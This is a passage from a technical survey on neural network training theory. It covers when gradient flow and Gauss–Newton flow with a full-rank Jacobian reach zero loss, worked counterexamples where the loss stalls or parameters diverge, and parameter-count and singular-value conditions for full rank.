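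The two flows can also converge to different limits. Take a model with three parameters whose two outputs are 10θ₁ and θ₂ + θ₁θ₃, with targets 10 and 1, and start it at the origin. The rows of J are (10, 0, 0) and (θ₃, 1, θ₁), so J has full rank everywhere. The interpolating solutions are the points with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 1. The ordinary flow corrects the first output far faster than the second, so θ₁ gets close to 1 almost at once. After that, θ₂ and θ₃ grow at nearly the same rate, and the flow ends close to (1, ½, ½). The rescaled flow keeps both outputs at the same fraction of their targets and ends at (1, 1/√2, 1 − 1/√2), or about (1, 0.71, 0.29).

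This effect is absent in two special cases. With a single output, J has only one row and both flows move the parameters along it, so they trace the same curve at different speeds. In a linear model the rows never change, and both flows end at the only interpolating solution reachable by moving along them. In general the rows turn as the parameters move, and the order in which training corrects the outputs affects where it ends.

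As long as J has full rank, how the outputs move under the rescaled flow depends only on their current values. Under the ordinary flow it also depends on the kernel, which can differ between parameters with equal outputs. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, studies models whose output is a product of two matrices, with an inner dimension larger than both output dimensions. Tao asks when, for a given start, one fixed rule recovers the kernel from the output along the trajectories of every smooth loss. If the start is drawn from any continuous distribution, such a rule exists with probability zero, except when the output is a single number. We can therefore infer little from the straight-line theorem about the path the outputs take in ordinary training.

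### When the Jacobian loses rank

If J does not have full rank, some output velocities are out of reach. The rescaled flow then gives

df/ds = −Pr,

where P = JJ⁺ is the orthogonal projection onto the output directions that some parameter change can produce. Write P⊥ = I − P for the projection onto the missing directions. In the time variable t, Chen and Muñoz Ewald obtain an exact formula for the deviation from the straight line:

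f(t) − [(1 − t)f(0) + ty] = ∫₀ᵗ U(t, t′) · (1 − t)/(1 − t′) · P⊥(t′)(f(0) − y) dt′.

The matrix U(t, t′) carries a deviation that arises at time t′ forward to time t. It starts as the identity at t = t′ and satisfies ∂U/∂t = P⊥(t)U/(1 − t). (The published statement has P in this last equation, but the proof gives P⊥.)

In the earlier training set with a duplicated photograph, suppose the two copies have targets 1 and 0, and both outputs start at 0. The missing direction is (1, −1). If J has no other loss of rank, P⊥ is constant, so the formula for the deviation simplifies to tP⊥(f(0) − y), which equals t(−½, ½). Adding this to the straight line t(1, 0) gives outputs of (t/2, t/2), which end at the average of the two targets. If the targets were equal, the deviation would be zero despite the rank loss.

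In this formula, a drop in rank affects the deviation only through the residual in the missing directions and how long the drop lasts. A drop at a single instant adds nothing to the integral, provided that the flow continues past that instant. The deviation cannot be computed from the formula before training, because P⊥ depends on the path the parameters take.

### Cross-entropy with positive labels

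For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the network's q outputs for an example pass through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum to obtain probabilities. With full rank, the rescaled flow moves the outputs for each example according to

df/ds = y − softmax(f),

where y now holds the label's probabilities. The components on the right add up to zero, so the sum c of the q outputs never changes. Among outputs with a given sum, the loss is strictly convex. If every component of y is positive, Chen and Muñoz Ewald show that the outputs converge to the only minimum with that sum:

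f_j = log y_j + (c − Σᵢ log yᵢ)/q.

With two classes, a label of (0.9, 0.1) and outputs that start at (0, 0), the outputs converge to about (1.10, −1.10), whose softmax is (0.9, 0.1). The network then reproduces the label exactly, but the loss is 0.325, which is the entropy of the label and the smallest possible cross-entropy. Zero training loss is therefore the wrong test of an exact fit here. With three or more classes the outputs generally follow a curve, so the straight-line result is specific to the squared loss. Labels give every class a positive probability when an example does not clearly belong to one class, or when someone perturbs labels that give one class probability 1. Without the perturbation, those labels have no finite minimiser.

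### Gauss–Newton and natural-gradient methods

The velocity −J⁺r is the step of the Gauss–Newton method for least squares, which is much older than these papers. The method replaces the outputs by their linear approximation f + J dθ and solves for the dθ that makes this equal to y. When there are more parameters than outputs, the shortest solution is dθ = −J⁺r. The method ignores the second derivatives of the outputs, so it uses JᵀJ in place of the Hessian. Taking only a fraction η of each step and letting η shrink to zero gives the rescaled flow.

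Natural-gradient descent leads to the same step by another route. It treats the network's output as the mean of a probability distribution and measures parameter changes by how much they alter that distribution. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use the fact that for squared error the matrix behind this measure, the Fisher information matrix, is JᵀJ/n. They studied the update

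θ ← θ − ηJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r,

which is the Euler discretisation of the rescaled flow, and proved that it converges in discrete time, four years before Chen's paper.

Their theorem requires J to have full rank at the start, where σ = σ₀. It also requires that, for some constant C below ½, the largest singular value of J(θ) − J(θ₀) is at most Cσ₀/3 whenever θ is within distance 3‖r(0)‖/σ₀ of θ₀. This second condition keeps σ above five sixths of σ₀ in that ball. For any positive step size η up to (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², the loss after k steps is then at most (1 − η)^k L(0). With C = 0.1, the largest permitted step size is about 0.66, and 13 steps of that size cut the loss by a factor of at least a million. Once C is fixed, neither the permitted step size nor the rate depends on σ₀, because each step moves the outputs by approximately −ηr whatever the kernel's eigenvalues are.

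Zhang and colleagues also showed that both conditions hold with high probability for a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, if the inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel. The required width grows like n⁴ and depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at infinite width. Their proof allows a step size that does not shrink as n grows, whereas comparable proofs for gradient descent needed steps of order 1/n. In the limit of infinite width, J stops changing and a single step with η = 1 reaches zero loss.

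Each step requires solving a linear system with qn unknowns. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with ten classes, the kernel has 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries and takes up about a terabyte in single precision. Zhang and colleagues therefore also analysed K-FAC, an approximation to natural-gradient descent that needs less computation, and proved that it converges linearly if the network is somewhat wider.

A small σ also makes the linear system hard to solve accurately, and practical methods often add damping. Cayci (2024), in *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks*, analyses a flow that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of (1 − ρ)JᵀJ + ρI. This gives another path between the two flows, with ordinary gradient flow at ρ = 1 and Gauss–Newton in the limit ρ → 0. If σ ≥ σ*, the loss for squared error falls at least as fast as

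exp(−2σ*²t/(ρ + (1 − ρ)σ*²)).

With ρ = σ*²/(1 + σ*²), the exponent is −(1 + σ*²)t, so the rate is at least 1 however small σ* is. But when σ* is small, ρ ≈ σ*², so the method keeps its speed only if the damping is as small as the problematic eigenvalues. Cayci proves that the parameters stay in the region where the bound on σ holds if the network is wide enough or its output scale is large enough, and also covers discrete time. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) gives a related discrete-time result for Newton's method, in which the outputs converge in probability to the targets as the number of steps grows, if the width grows fast enough with it.

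Faster convergence on the training set does not determine how well the network predicts new data. Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023), in *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, trained networks with one hidden layer on synthetic data from a smaller "teacher" network. Gauss–Newton consistently reached an interpolating solution faster than gradient descent. Its solutions predicted new data well when the random initial weights were small and the steps were small enough to slow convergence. This fits the three-parameter example, in which the two flows reached different exact solutions.

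### Measurements of the smallest singular value

Whether a training method keeps J from losing rank is partly an empirical question. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (Zheng, Wang and Yang, May 2026) measured the smallest singular value of J during training. The simplest task was to fit x² at 256 evenly spaced points between −10 and 10. The network had one hidden layer of 10 tanh units and 31 parameters in all, and training started where the smallest singular value was large.

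They trained in a series of outer steps instead of running each optimiser directly on the loss. In each step, the optimiser's objective was the loss plus a penalty for moving the outputs far from their previous values. They computed the smallest singular value of the 256 × 31 Jacobian during training. With Gauss–Newton, it settled at around 10⁻². It fell to about 10⁻¹⁴, close to the limit of machine precision, with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent with adaptive step sizes, and with L-BFGS, which builds an approximate Hessian from past gradients. It fell to a similar level with four other optimisers.

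All the methods fitted the function reasonably well, so they had found quite different parameters for nearly the same outputs. A second task, a sum of cosines in ten dimensions, used 1,000 points and 385 parameters. The final training losses do not favour Gauss–Newton on both tasks:

| Optimiser | Loss, x² | Loss, ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 0.00033 | 0.00075 |
| L-BFGS | 0.0025 | 0.00053 |
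| Adam | 0.13 | 0.0056 |
| SOAP | 0.93 | 0.00035 |

The measurements are weak evidence for the argument about zero loss, which needs every output change to be achievable through some parameter change. Both networks have fewer parameters than targets, so J cannot have the full rank this requires, and its smallest singular value shows only whether every parameter change affects the outputs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Gauss–Newton naturally preserves the latter property, but leave open why. They also trained an overparameterised network, with 901 parameters and 256 points, and Gauss–Newton reached the lowest training loss of all the optimisers. The plots for that experiment show only the loss, not the singular values.

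## Why full rank at every moment does not guarantee zero loss

If J has full rank at every moment of training, gradient flow cannot stop while the loss is positive, but the loss can keep falling forever and still level off above zero. The bound L(t) ≤ L(0) · exp(−2 ∫₀ᵗ σ(s)² ds) allows this whenever the integral stays finite as t → ∞. With one training example and one output, J is a single row, σ is its length, and the bound is an equality, so the integral determines exactly how far the loss falls.

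Classical theorems on gradient descent leave the same gap. As *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2019) points out, these theorems prove that every limit point is stationary, but not that a limit point exists.

### A target out of reach

Take a model with one parameter θ, output arctan θ and target 2. Its Jacobian, 1/(1 + θ²), is positive for every θ. But arctan θ never reaches π/2 ≈ 1.571, so no θ fits the target. The flow is

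dθ/dt = (2 − arctan θ)/(1 + θ²),

and the right-hand side is always positive. So θ grows without limit, roughly like (1.29t)^(1/3), and the loss tends to ½(2 − π/2)² ≈ 0.092.

Full rank is a local property and does not determine how far the network's output can move. Gradient flow can converge only to a stationary point, which would require an exact fit or a loss of rank. Neither occurs here, so the flow does not converge.

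### An attainable target that the flow never reaches

One might hope that the argument works once an exact fit exists. It does not. Start with the one-parameter output v⁴ − 2v² and target 1. At v = 0 the derivative is zero, and the loss has a local minimum of ½ there, because moving v a little in either direction lowers the output, away from the target. Now add a second parameter u and let

f(u, v) = v⁴ − 2v² − e^(−u).

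The derivative with respect to u is e^(−u), which is never zero, so J has full rank everywhere. f takes every real value, and it equals 1 at many points, including (0, 1.653) to three decimals. The bad local minimum has moved to u = ∞, so none remains at any finite point.

Gradient flow can still go there. The flow equations are

du/dt = −r e^(−u),  dv/dt = 4rv(1 − v²).

If |v| < 1, the output is negative, so r is below −1. Then v moves towards 0, and e^u grows at the rate −r, which is more than 1, so u tends to infinity. Both v⁴ − 2v² and e^(−u) tend to 0, so the output does too. From the starting point (0, ½), the loss falls from 2.97 towards ½ but stays above it.

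The same happens from every start with |v| < 1. On the two lines |v| = 1, v stays fixed and the loss tends to 2. When |v| > 1 at the start, the flow reaches an exact fit. If the output is too low, |v| grows, and if it is too high, u falls. In both cases one entry of J grows in absolute value, which keeps σ away from zero. If v starts from a standard normal distribution, the flow fails to reach zero loss with probability 0.68.

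This example is relevant to Chen and Moore's claim that, for a simple class of networks with linearly independent inputs, "continuous gradient descent drives the system to the zero-loss minimizer". These networks apply an affine map h = Wx + b to an input x with M coordinates, then apply a fixed function that maps the M coordinates of h to a single number. This function must be a surjective submersion, meaning that it takes every real value and its derivative is never zero.

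The function f satisfies their hypotheses with M = 2. Take a single nonzero input x, so that linear independence is automatic. Under gradient flow on W and b, the vector h moves with velocity

dh/dt = −(1 + ‖x‖²) r ∇f(h),

which is the flow above, sped up by a constant factor. If h starts at (0, ½), J has full rank for all time and the loss tends to ½. Their theorem that J has full rank is correct, but the claim does not follow from it, and is false without a further condition on σ.

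The lower bound on the tangent kernel assumed in Chen and Muñoz Ewald's 2023 theorem would guarantee zero loss. The strip |v| < 1 traps the flow forever, whereas the regions Chen describes trap it for a long time.

The rescaled flow does not reach zero loss either. With a single output, it follows the same curve as the ordinary flow, but its time advances by σ² dt when the ordinary flow's time advances by dt. The residual shrinks in size from 2.4375 to 1 over the infinite run of the ordinary flow, so the rescaled flow covers the same route in time ln 2.4375 ≈ 0.89. At that moment u reaches infinity and the flow breaks down, with the output 59 per cent of the way along the straight line to its target. This does not contradict Chen's theorem, which assumes a solution that exists for all time, although the abstract of his paper mentions only the rank condition.

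### A bad minimum at infinity in matrix completion

The function f is contrived, but the same thing happens in matrix completion, a standard problem where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*, use a 2 × 2 matrix with entries xᵢyⱼ, three of which should equal 1. The outputs are x₁y₁, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂, so there are four parameters and three targets. Setting every parameter to 1 gives an exact fit.

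Josz and Li ran gradient descent on this loss ten times with step size 0.01, starting from random points with coordinates between −1 and 1. In three of the runs, the parameters headed for infinity and the loss levelled off above its minimum. This happened even though every local minimum of this loss is global and the loss curves downwards in some direction at every other stationary point, which should make gradient descent succeed from almost every start.

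J has full rank whenever x₂y₁ is nonzero. If x₂y₁ is negative, the middle output alone keeps the loss above ½. To change the sign of x₂y₁, the flow must pass through x₂ = 0 or y₁ = 0, where two of the three outputs are zero and the loss is at least 1. Since the loss only falls, x₂y₁ stays negative if the flow starts with x₂y₁ < 0 and a loss below 1. For example, the flow can start at x = (−2, ½), y = (−½, 2), where the loss is 0.78. There are no stationary points with x₂y₁ < 0, so the parameters diverge to infinity while J keeps full rank and the loss stays above ½.

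According to Josz and Li, researchers on binary classification were already worried about "attractors at infinity" in the mid-1990s. In a more recent case that resembles the construction of f, one group proved that adding a single exponential neuron to a network removes all its bad local minima, but others soon noticed that the neuron only moves them to infinity.

### Rank lost only in the limit

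The parameters can also converge to a finite point where J has lower rank. Let the output be ab, with target 1. The Jacobian is the row (b, a), so σ² = a² + b², and J loses rank only at the origin. The flow is

da/dt = −rb,  db/dt = −ra.

From (1, −1), symmetry keeps b = −a for all time, and small steps of gradient descent preserve this too. The equation for a becomes da/dt = −a(1 + a²), with the solution

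a² = 1/(2e^(2t) − 1).

This is positive at every finite time, so J always has full rank. But the flow converges to a saddle at the origin, so the loss falls only from 2 to ½.

Almost every other start is safe, because of a conserved quantity. The flow equations give

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2rab + 2rab = 0.

Since a² + b² is at least |a² − b²|, σ² never falls below the starting value of |a² − b²|. If |a| and |b| differ at the start, the loss therefore converges to zero exponentially. If a = b ≠ 0, the conserved quantity is zero and gives no useful bound, but both parameters still move monotonically to 1 or to −1, where the output is exact. The loss fails to converge to zero only from starts on the line b = −a, which a random start misses with probability one.

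Gradient flow is still slow when it starts near the line. From (1, −0.99), it first approaches the saddle and then leaves it. The loss is 0.48 at time 3, 0.11 at time 5 and about 0.0001 at time 7. The conserved quantity is only 0.0199, so the guaranteed upper bound on the loss at time 7 is still 1.5.

In this model the parameters cannot go to infinity. If one of them grew without limit, the other would have to grow too to keep the conserved quantity constant, and the loss would then rise. Josz and Li prove more generally that deep linear networks, which multiply by matrices without any activation function, have no bad minima at infinity. This is consistent with an example from Liang and colleagues in which the loss falls towards ½ as the parameters go to infinity, because no gradient flow can follow that path. Their example has output xyz and target 1, and the path consists of the points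 (−1/k, √k, 1/k) as k grows. Any flow in that example keeps x² − y² constant, but x² − y² changes without limit along these points.

### Where a flow can end up

For many networks these are the only possibilities. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks with smooth activation functions such as the logistic function, tanh, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and GELU. They prove that gradient flow either converges to a stationary point or the norm of its parameters tends to infinity. For the squared loss, a flow along which J keeps full rank can therefore miss zero loss either by converging to a rank-deficient point, as ab does, or by diverging to infinity, as f does.

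The second case contradicts a remark in the 2023 paper by Chen and Muñoz Ewald that the loss always converges to a stationary value under gradient flow. The loss built from f is stationary only at exact fits, so its only stationary value is 0, yet the loss can tend to ½. Kranz and colleagues use the right notion for such limits, an *asymptotic critical value*. This is a number c for which some sequence of parameters goes to infinity with the loss tending to c and ‖θ‖·‖∇L‖ tending to 0. In the example, ‖θ‖ grows like log t and the gradient shrinks like 1/t, so their product tends to 0 and ½ is an asymptotic critical value.

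Theorems about very wide networks can have the same gap. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, work in the limit of infinitely many hidden neurons or attention heads, where training changes a probability distribution over parameters. They prove that if this distribution converges, its limit is a global minimiser of the loss, but they assume the convergence itself.

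### Conditions that rule the failures out

The exponential bound suggests the weakest repair. If the integral of σ² over all time is infinite, the loss tends to zero. This allows σ to shrink, as long as σ² falls no faster than about 1/t. The examples with one output, including two from earlier sections, fall on either side of that threshold:

| Output and target | σ² at late times | Integral of σ² | Limit of the loss |
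|---|---|---|---|
| θ³, target 0, from 1 | 0.75/t | infinite | 0 |
| θ/(θ² + 1), target 0, from above 1 | 0.25/t | infinite | 0 |
| arctan θ, target 2, from 0 | 0.71/t^(4/3) | 1.54 | 0.092 |
| f(u, v), target 1, from (0, ½) | 1/t² | 0.89 | ½ |
| ab, target 1, from (1, −1) | e^(−2t) | 0.69 | ½ |

The loss tends to zero in both rows, even though J loses rank in the limit in the first and the parameters diverge in the second. Whether the loss tends to zero depends on how quickly σ vanishes. With several outputs the condition is sufficient but no longer necessary, because the residual may have little or no component in the direction in which J is weak.

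The integral depends on the whole path, so one cannot check it before training. The ball condition from the analysis of gradient flow, that σ ≥ σ* > 0 within distance ‖r(0)‖/σ* of the start, avoids this. Because it implies that an exact fit exists, it also excludes the arctan failure. For the output ab, σ is the distance from the origin. At distance R from the start θ₀ it is at least ‖θ₀‖ − R, and the best choice is R = ½‖θ₀‖. The condition then becomes

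a² + b² ≥ 4|ab − 1|.

The start (2, 0) satisfies it, with σ* = 1. The start (1, 0) does not, although the conserved quantity shows that the flow from there converges too.

The ball condition can be refined, because it uses one value σ* for the whole ball and σ is often larger near the start. Let m(ρ) be the smallest value of σ within distance ρ of the start. When the parameters have travelled a distance ℓ, ‖r‖ is falling by at least m(ℓ) per unit of distance. So if the integral of m(ρ) from 0 to infinity exceeds ‖r(0)‖, the parameters travel only a finite distance and the flow converges to zero loss. For arctan θ starting from θ = 0, the ball condition covers only targets up to ½ in size. The integral of 1/(1 + ρ²) is π/2, so the refined condition covers every target that the model can reach.

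If J has full rank at every point of parameter space, a bounded path is enough to give the uniform bound on σ, because a continuous positive function has a positive minimum on a closed bounded region. One way to keep the path bounded is to add a penalty that grows with the weights. Liang and colleagues do this for a binary classifier with one hidden layer of at least n + 1 units that square their positive inputs. With a suitable cubic penalty on every weight, the total loss tends to infinity as the weights grow in any direction, and every local minimum classifies all the training examples correctly. But the penalty is positive for any nonzero weights, so these minima do not have zero total loss.

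Kranz and colleagues proved that for each network and dataset their theorem covers, there is some ε > 0 such that once the loss is within ε of its infimum (greatest lower bound), it converges to the infimum under the flow. In the example with f, any start with a loss of at most ½ lies outside the strip and leads to zero loss. The theorem does not give a value for ε in general, so it does not show whether a particular training run will reach the infimum.

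### Losses without an attained minimum

Sometimes the parameters must diverge for training to succeed. Cross-entropy with one-hot labels, which give probability one to the correct class, is the most common case. Take a classifier with two classes and a single parameter θ, which gives the correct class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which is positive for every θ. The Jacobian is constant and equal to 1, so σ could not behave better. The flow from θ = 0 satisfies

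θ + e^θ = t + 1,

so θ grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t, reaching about 0.01 at time 100. A uniform bound on σ therefore gives neither an exponential rate nor a limit for the parameters here.

A constant lower bound σ ≥ σ* > 0 throughout training does still drive cross-entropy to zero. Under this bound, the loss falls at a rate of at least σ*² times the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the labels. The loss cannot fall by more than its starting value, so this distance must become arbitrarily small during training. When the distance is small, every correct class has a probability close to one, so the loss is close to zero, and it cannot rise again.

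The squared loss can lack a minimum as well. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, analyse a network with one input, one logistic hidden neuron and one output, trained on three distinct inputs. It has four parameters, more than the number of targets. Its output is either constant or strictly monotone in the input, which decides what it can fit. In order of increasing input:

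- Targets 0, ½, 1 have an exact fit.
- Targets 0, 0, 1 have none, because a strictly monotone function cannot take the same value twice. But the loss comes arbitrarily close to zero as the neuron's input weight grows and its response approaches a step.
- Targets 1, 0, 1 keep the loss above ¼. It can approach this value but never reach it.

So counting parameters does not settle whether an exact fit exists, even for a network this small.

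Gallon and colleagues also consider fitting a function on a whole interval, which corresponds to having infinitely many examples. For networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons and one of several common smooth activation functions, they find a polynomial target for which no parameters attain the infimum of the loss. If the loss tends to this infimum under gradient flow or gradient descent, the parameters must diverge. With ReLU, a best fit exists for every Lipschitz continuous target (one whose slope is bounded), but can fail to exist for a target with a jump. For a step function and at least two hidden neurons, they prove that all stationary points have a loss above some positive threshold, so every gradient flow that starts below the threshold diverges.

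Kranz and colleagues extend the result for polynomials to finite training sets and deep networks. For example, two softplus neurons with input weights ε and −ε, output weights 4/ε² and a suitable output bias approximate x² with an error of about ε²x⁴/24. For ε = 0.1 and x between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.0004, and the output weights are 400. A smaller error requires larger weights. The fit is never exact on a large enough set of points, because a softplus network grows at most linearly for large inputs and x² grows faster. Once the loss is small enough, gradient flow therefore drives it to zero and the parameters to infinity. The theorem fixes the network first and then requires enough examples, so it does not guarantee that p ≥ qn.

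Kranz and colleagues trained small networks on polynomials with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and the norm of the parameters grew as the loss fell. The norm also grew when they trained a GELU network with cross-entropy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It is impossible to tell from a finite run whether the parameters diverge or converge to a distant point. Their proofs cover only gradient flow. To extend the proofs to gradient descent, they would need to control the Hessian along a path that leaves every bounded region.

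## Which networks and data give a full-rank Jacobian

The argument for zero loss assumes that the Jacobian has full rank. Whether it does depends on the network's size, architecture, inputs and current parameters. Size is the easiest to check, because full rank requires p ≥ qn.

### Counting parameters and targets

A classifier for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 has 500,000 targets, ten per image, so a full-rank Jacobian requires at least 500,000 parameters. A network with 3,072 inputs, one for each number in an image, and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units has 1,578,506 parameters, about three times that minimum.

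On ImageNet, by contrast, J cannot have full rank for a network with 24 million parameters and one output for each of the 1,000 classes, because the 1.2 million images give 1.2 billion targets, fifty times the number of parameters. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, point out that 24 million parameters were enough to fit random labels on these images. They compare parameters with images, which is the right count for a network with one output. The network with 1,000 outputs could still classify the images correctly without matching the targets.

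Pretraining a large language model falls much further short of the threshold. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and has one output for every token in its vocabulary. The last two rows of the table assume, for illustration, 100 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000, and either 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text or 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning text.

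| Training task | Parameters | Targets | p ≥ qn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 512 hidden units | 1.6 million | 500,000 | yes |
| ImageNet, random labels | 24 million | 1.2 billion | no |
| Language model, pretraining | 100 billion | 10¹⁸ | no |
| Language model, fine-tuning | 100 billion | 10 billion | yes |

Even with a single target per token, the pretraining run would have a hundred targets for each parameter. An exact fit is also impossible because the same passage can continue in different ways in different documents. The full-rank argument therefore applies to networks large enough to match every target, such as image classifiers on modest datasets or large models fine-tuned on small ones, and cannot explain why pretraining lowers the loss.

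In a ReLU network, the rank of J is always less than the number of parameters, p. If we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the outputs stay the same. J therefore maps the corresponding direction in parameter space to zero, and each hidden unit lowers the maximum possible rank by one. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, the largest rank J attains, over all parameters and all finite sets of inputs, is exactly p minus the number of hidden units. In the CIFAR-10 network, this subtracts only 512 from 1.6 million. Their result concerns the best choice of parameters and inputs, so it does not guarantee this rank on a particular dataset.

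### More input coordinates than examples

Chen and Moore's guarantees apply when the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input coordinates as examples. For a linear model with one output, the rows of J are the inputs, so J has full rank exactly when they are linearly independent. Linear independence also gives J full rank in their networks with one affine layer h = Wx + b and a fixed function g whose gradient is never zero.

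By the chain rule, the derivative of g(h) with respect to an entry of W is a partial derivative of g times a coordinate of x. Each example's row of J therefore contains a scaled copy of that example's input for each coordinate of h, followed by the derivatives with respect to the biases. To handle such rows, Chen and Moore prove a lemma about tensor products. It concerns two matrices A and B with n rows each, and a third matrix whose i-th row lists every product of an entry in row i of A with an entry in row i of B. If the rows of A are linearly independent and B has no zero row, then the rows of the third matrix are linearly independent.

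Suppose that a linear combination of the rows of the third matrix equals zero, with coefficients c₁, …, cₙ that are not all zero. Choose a row k with c_k ≠ 0 and a column of B whose k-th entry is not zero. Restricting the combination to the products that use this column gives a linear combination of the rows of A that also equals zero, in which the coefficient of row i is cᵢ times the i-th entry of the chosen column. The k-th coefficient is not zero, which contradicts the independence of the rows of A. In the application, A holds the inputs and B the gradients of g.

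The result extends to deep networks with a strictly increasing smooth activation function, if every weight matrix after the first has full rank. The later layers then act as the function g. The proof also requires that no layer after the first hidden layer is wider than the one before it, because a matrix that maps to a wider layer cannot produce every change in that layer, even if it has full rank. Chen and Moore treat one output, but the same reasoning covers q outputs. If a linear combination of the rows of J is zero, each example's part of it must also be zero, because the inputs are linearly independent. Each part involves only the q gradients of that example's outputs, which are linearly independent, so every coefficient in the combination is zero.

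Chen and Moore also construct an exact fit without any training. Their construction uses hidden layers of the same width as the input and an activation function that takes every positive value exactly once. They fix full-rank weight matrices for the later layers and work backwards from the targets. At each layer, a large enough shift of the bias makes all the required activations positive, so they can invert the activation function and move to the layer before. Finally, they solve a linear system for the first weight matrix. A solution exists because the inputs are linearly independent.

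For example, a network with two hidden units, activation function e^z, output weights of 1 and an output bias of −3 can exactly fit the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets 1 and −1. The activations must add up to 4 for the first input and 2 for the second, so (2, 2) and (1, 1) work. Their logarithms, about (0.69, 0.69) and (0, 0), are the columns of the first weight matrix. J has full rank at this solution and, by continuity, close to it, so gradient flow converges to zero loss from any start that is near enough.

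J can lose rank in more ways when the network is deeper. With one hidden layer, one output and linearly independent inputs, J can lose rank only where all the output weights are zero. If the network has m hidden units, this set has m fewer dimensions than the parameter space. In the three-parameter network, which has one hidden unit, it is the plane c = 0. In a deeper network, J can also lose rank when a weight matrix in the middle loses rank. If a ReLU layer returns zero for every example, the parameters before it have no effect and the layers after it receive the same input for every example, so with one output J has rank at most one.

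Depth can also make σ small while J keeps full rank. Each hidden layer multiplies the derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights by the slope of its activation function. Where a smoothed ReLU has slope 0.01, three hidden layers reduce these derivatives by a factor of a million. But the comparison is unfair to deep networks, because linear regression already fits any targets when the inputs are linearly independent, so extra layers can't improve the fit.

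These guarantees cover few real datasets. At most 3,072 CIFAR-10 images can be linearly independent, about 6 per cent of the training set. If the inputs are linearly dependent, full rank has to come from the nonlinearity. Chen and Moore show that this is possible when there are more input coordinates than examples and the n vectors h are all different, because some polynomial g then gives J full rank. Their results do not cover datasets with more examples than coordinates.

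### Activation patterns of ReLU networks

For ReLU networks with more examples than input coordinates, the rank depends largely on which units are active on which examples. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, start with one hidden layer of m units without biases, one output, and inputs with d coordinates. They use an m × n table with a one where a unit is active on an example and a zero where it is inactive. The hidden weights that produce the same table form a region in which the outputs are linear in those weights. Each row of the corresponding block of J is again a product, this time of an example's column in the table with its input. If the output weights are all nonzero, they scale these products without changing the rank.

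For almost every dataset, all but a fraction ε of the tables give a full-rank Jacobian if md ≥ n and m is at least of order log(n/(εd)). Full rank requires at least n hidden weights, and the network has md of them, so this is close to the smallest possible size. The proof uses a theorem of Bourgain, Vu and Wood that a large square matrix of random zeros and ones is very unlikely to be singular.

This result is limited because most of the tables may not occur for any choice of weights. For example, a unit without a bias can only split ten inputs in the plane along a line through the origin, which gives 20 of the 1,024 possible patterns. If n ≤ d and the inputs are in general position, every table occurs, and the theorem describes the network's actual regions. If n is much larger than d, so few of the tables occur that all of those could be among the exceptions.

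Karhadkar and colleagues close this gap for inputs with a single coordinate and units with biases. Each unit is then active on one side of a threshold, so it can have only 2n activation patterns, and J has full rank once the units cover enough different ones. A width of 2n log(n/ε) achieves this in all but a fraction ε of the regions that occur. For 100 examples and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,840 units and 5,500 parameters. If at least 2n log(2n/ε) units have positive output weights and at least that many have negative ones, all but a fraction ε of the regions also contain parameters that fit the data exactly.

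Regions differ in size, so their number does not give the probability that a random start has full rank. For Gaussian weights, Karhadkar and colleagues prove that this probability is at least 1 − ε if

m ≥ (8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1).

The number γ measures how well a random unit distinguishes the examples. It is a lower bound on the probability that the unit's zeros and ones, combined using any fixed coefficients that are not all zero, give a nonzero result. The width needed for full rank also depended on n/d in the paper's experiments on random data, which used 100 trials for each size. This width grew linearly with n when d was fixed, and stayed constant when d grew in proportion to n.

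### The smallest singular value at a random start

A convergence rate requires a lower bound on σ, which full rank alone does not provide. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) shows that one wide layer is enough for such a bound in a deep ReLU network with one output. This layer needs about n units, up to logarithmic factors, and can be anywhere between the input and the output. The other layers can be much narrower. The inputs must be drawn independently from a distribution, such as a Gaussian, that is not too concentrated in a few directions and whose tails are not too heavy.

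The proof uses the n × m matrix of the wide layer's outputs, in much the same way as Yu and Chen did in the 1990s. The method needs this matrix to have rank n, which is impossible if the layer has fewer than n units. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a layer of 50,000 units that takes the images directly as input has 154 million weights, although a full-rank Jacobian for a network with one output requires only that there be at least 50,000 parameters.

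Bombari and colleagues reduced the number of parameters needed to about n, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen by more than a constant factor. They use the block of J for the weights between the last two hidden layers. Each row of this block contains the products of one layer's outputs with the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the inputs of the next layer's units. If both layers have only slightly more than √n units, neither factor alone has rank n, so Chen and Moore's lemma does not apply. But each row has more than n entries, and with random data and weights the rows are linearly independent with high probability.

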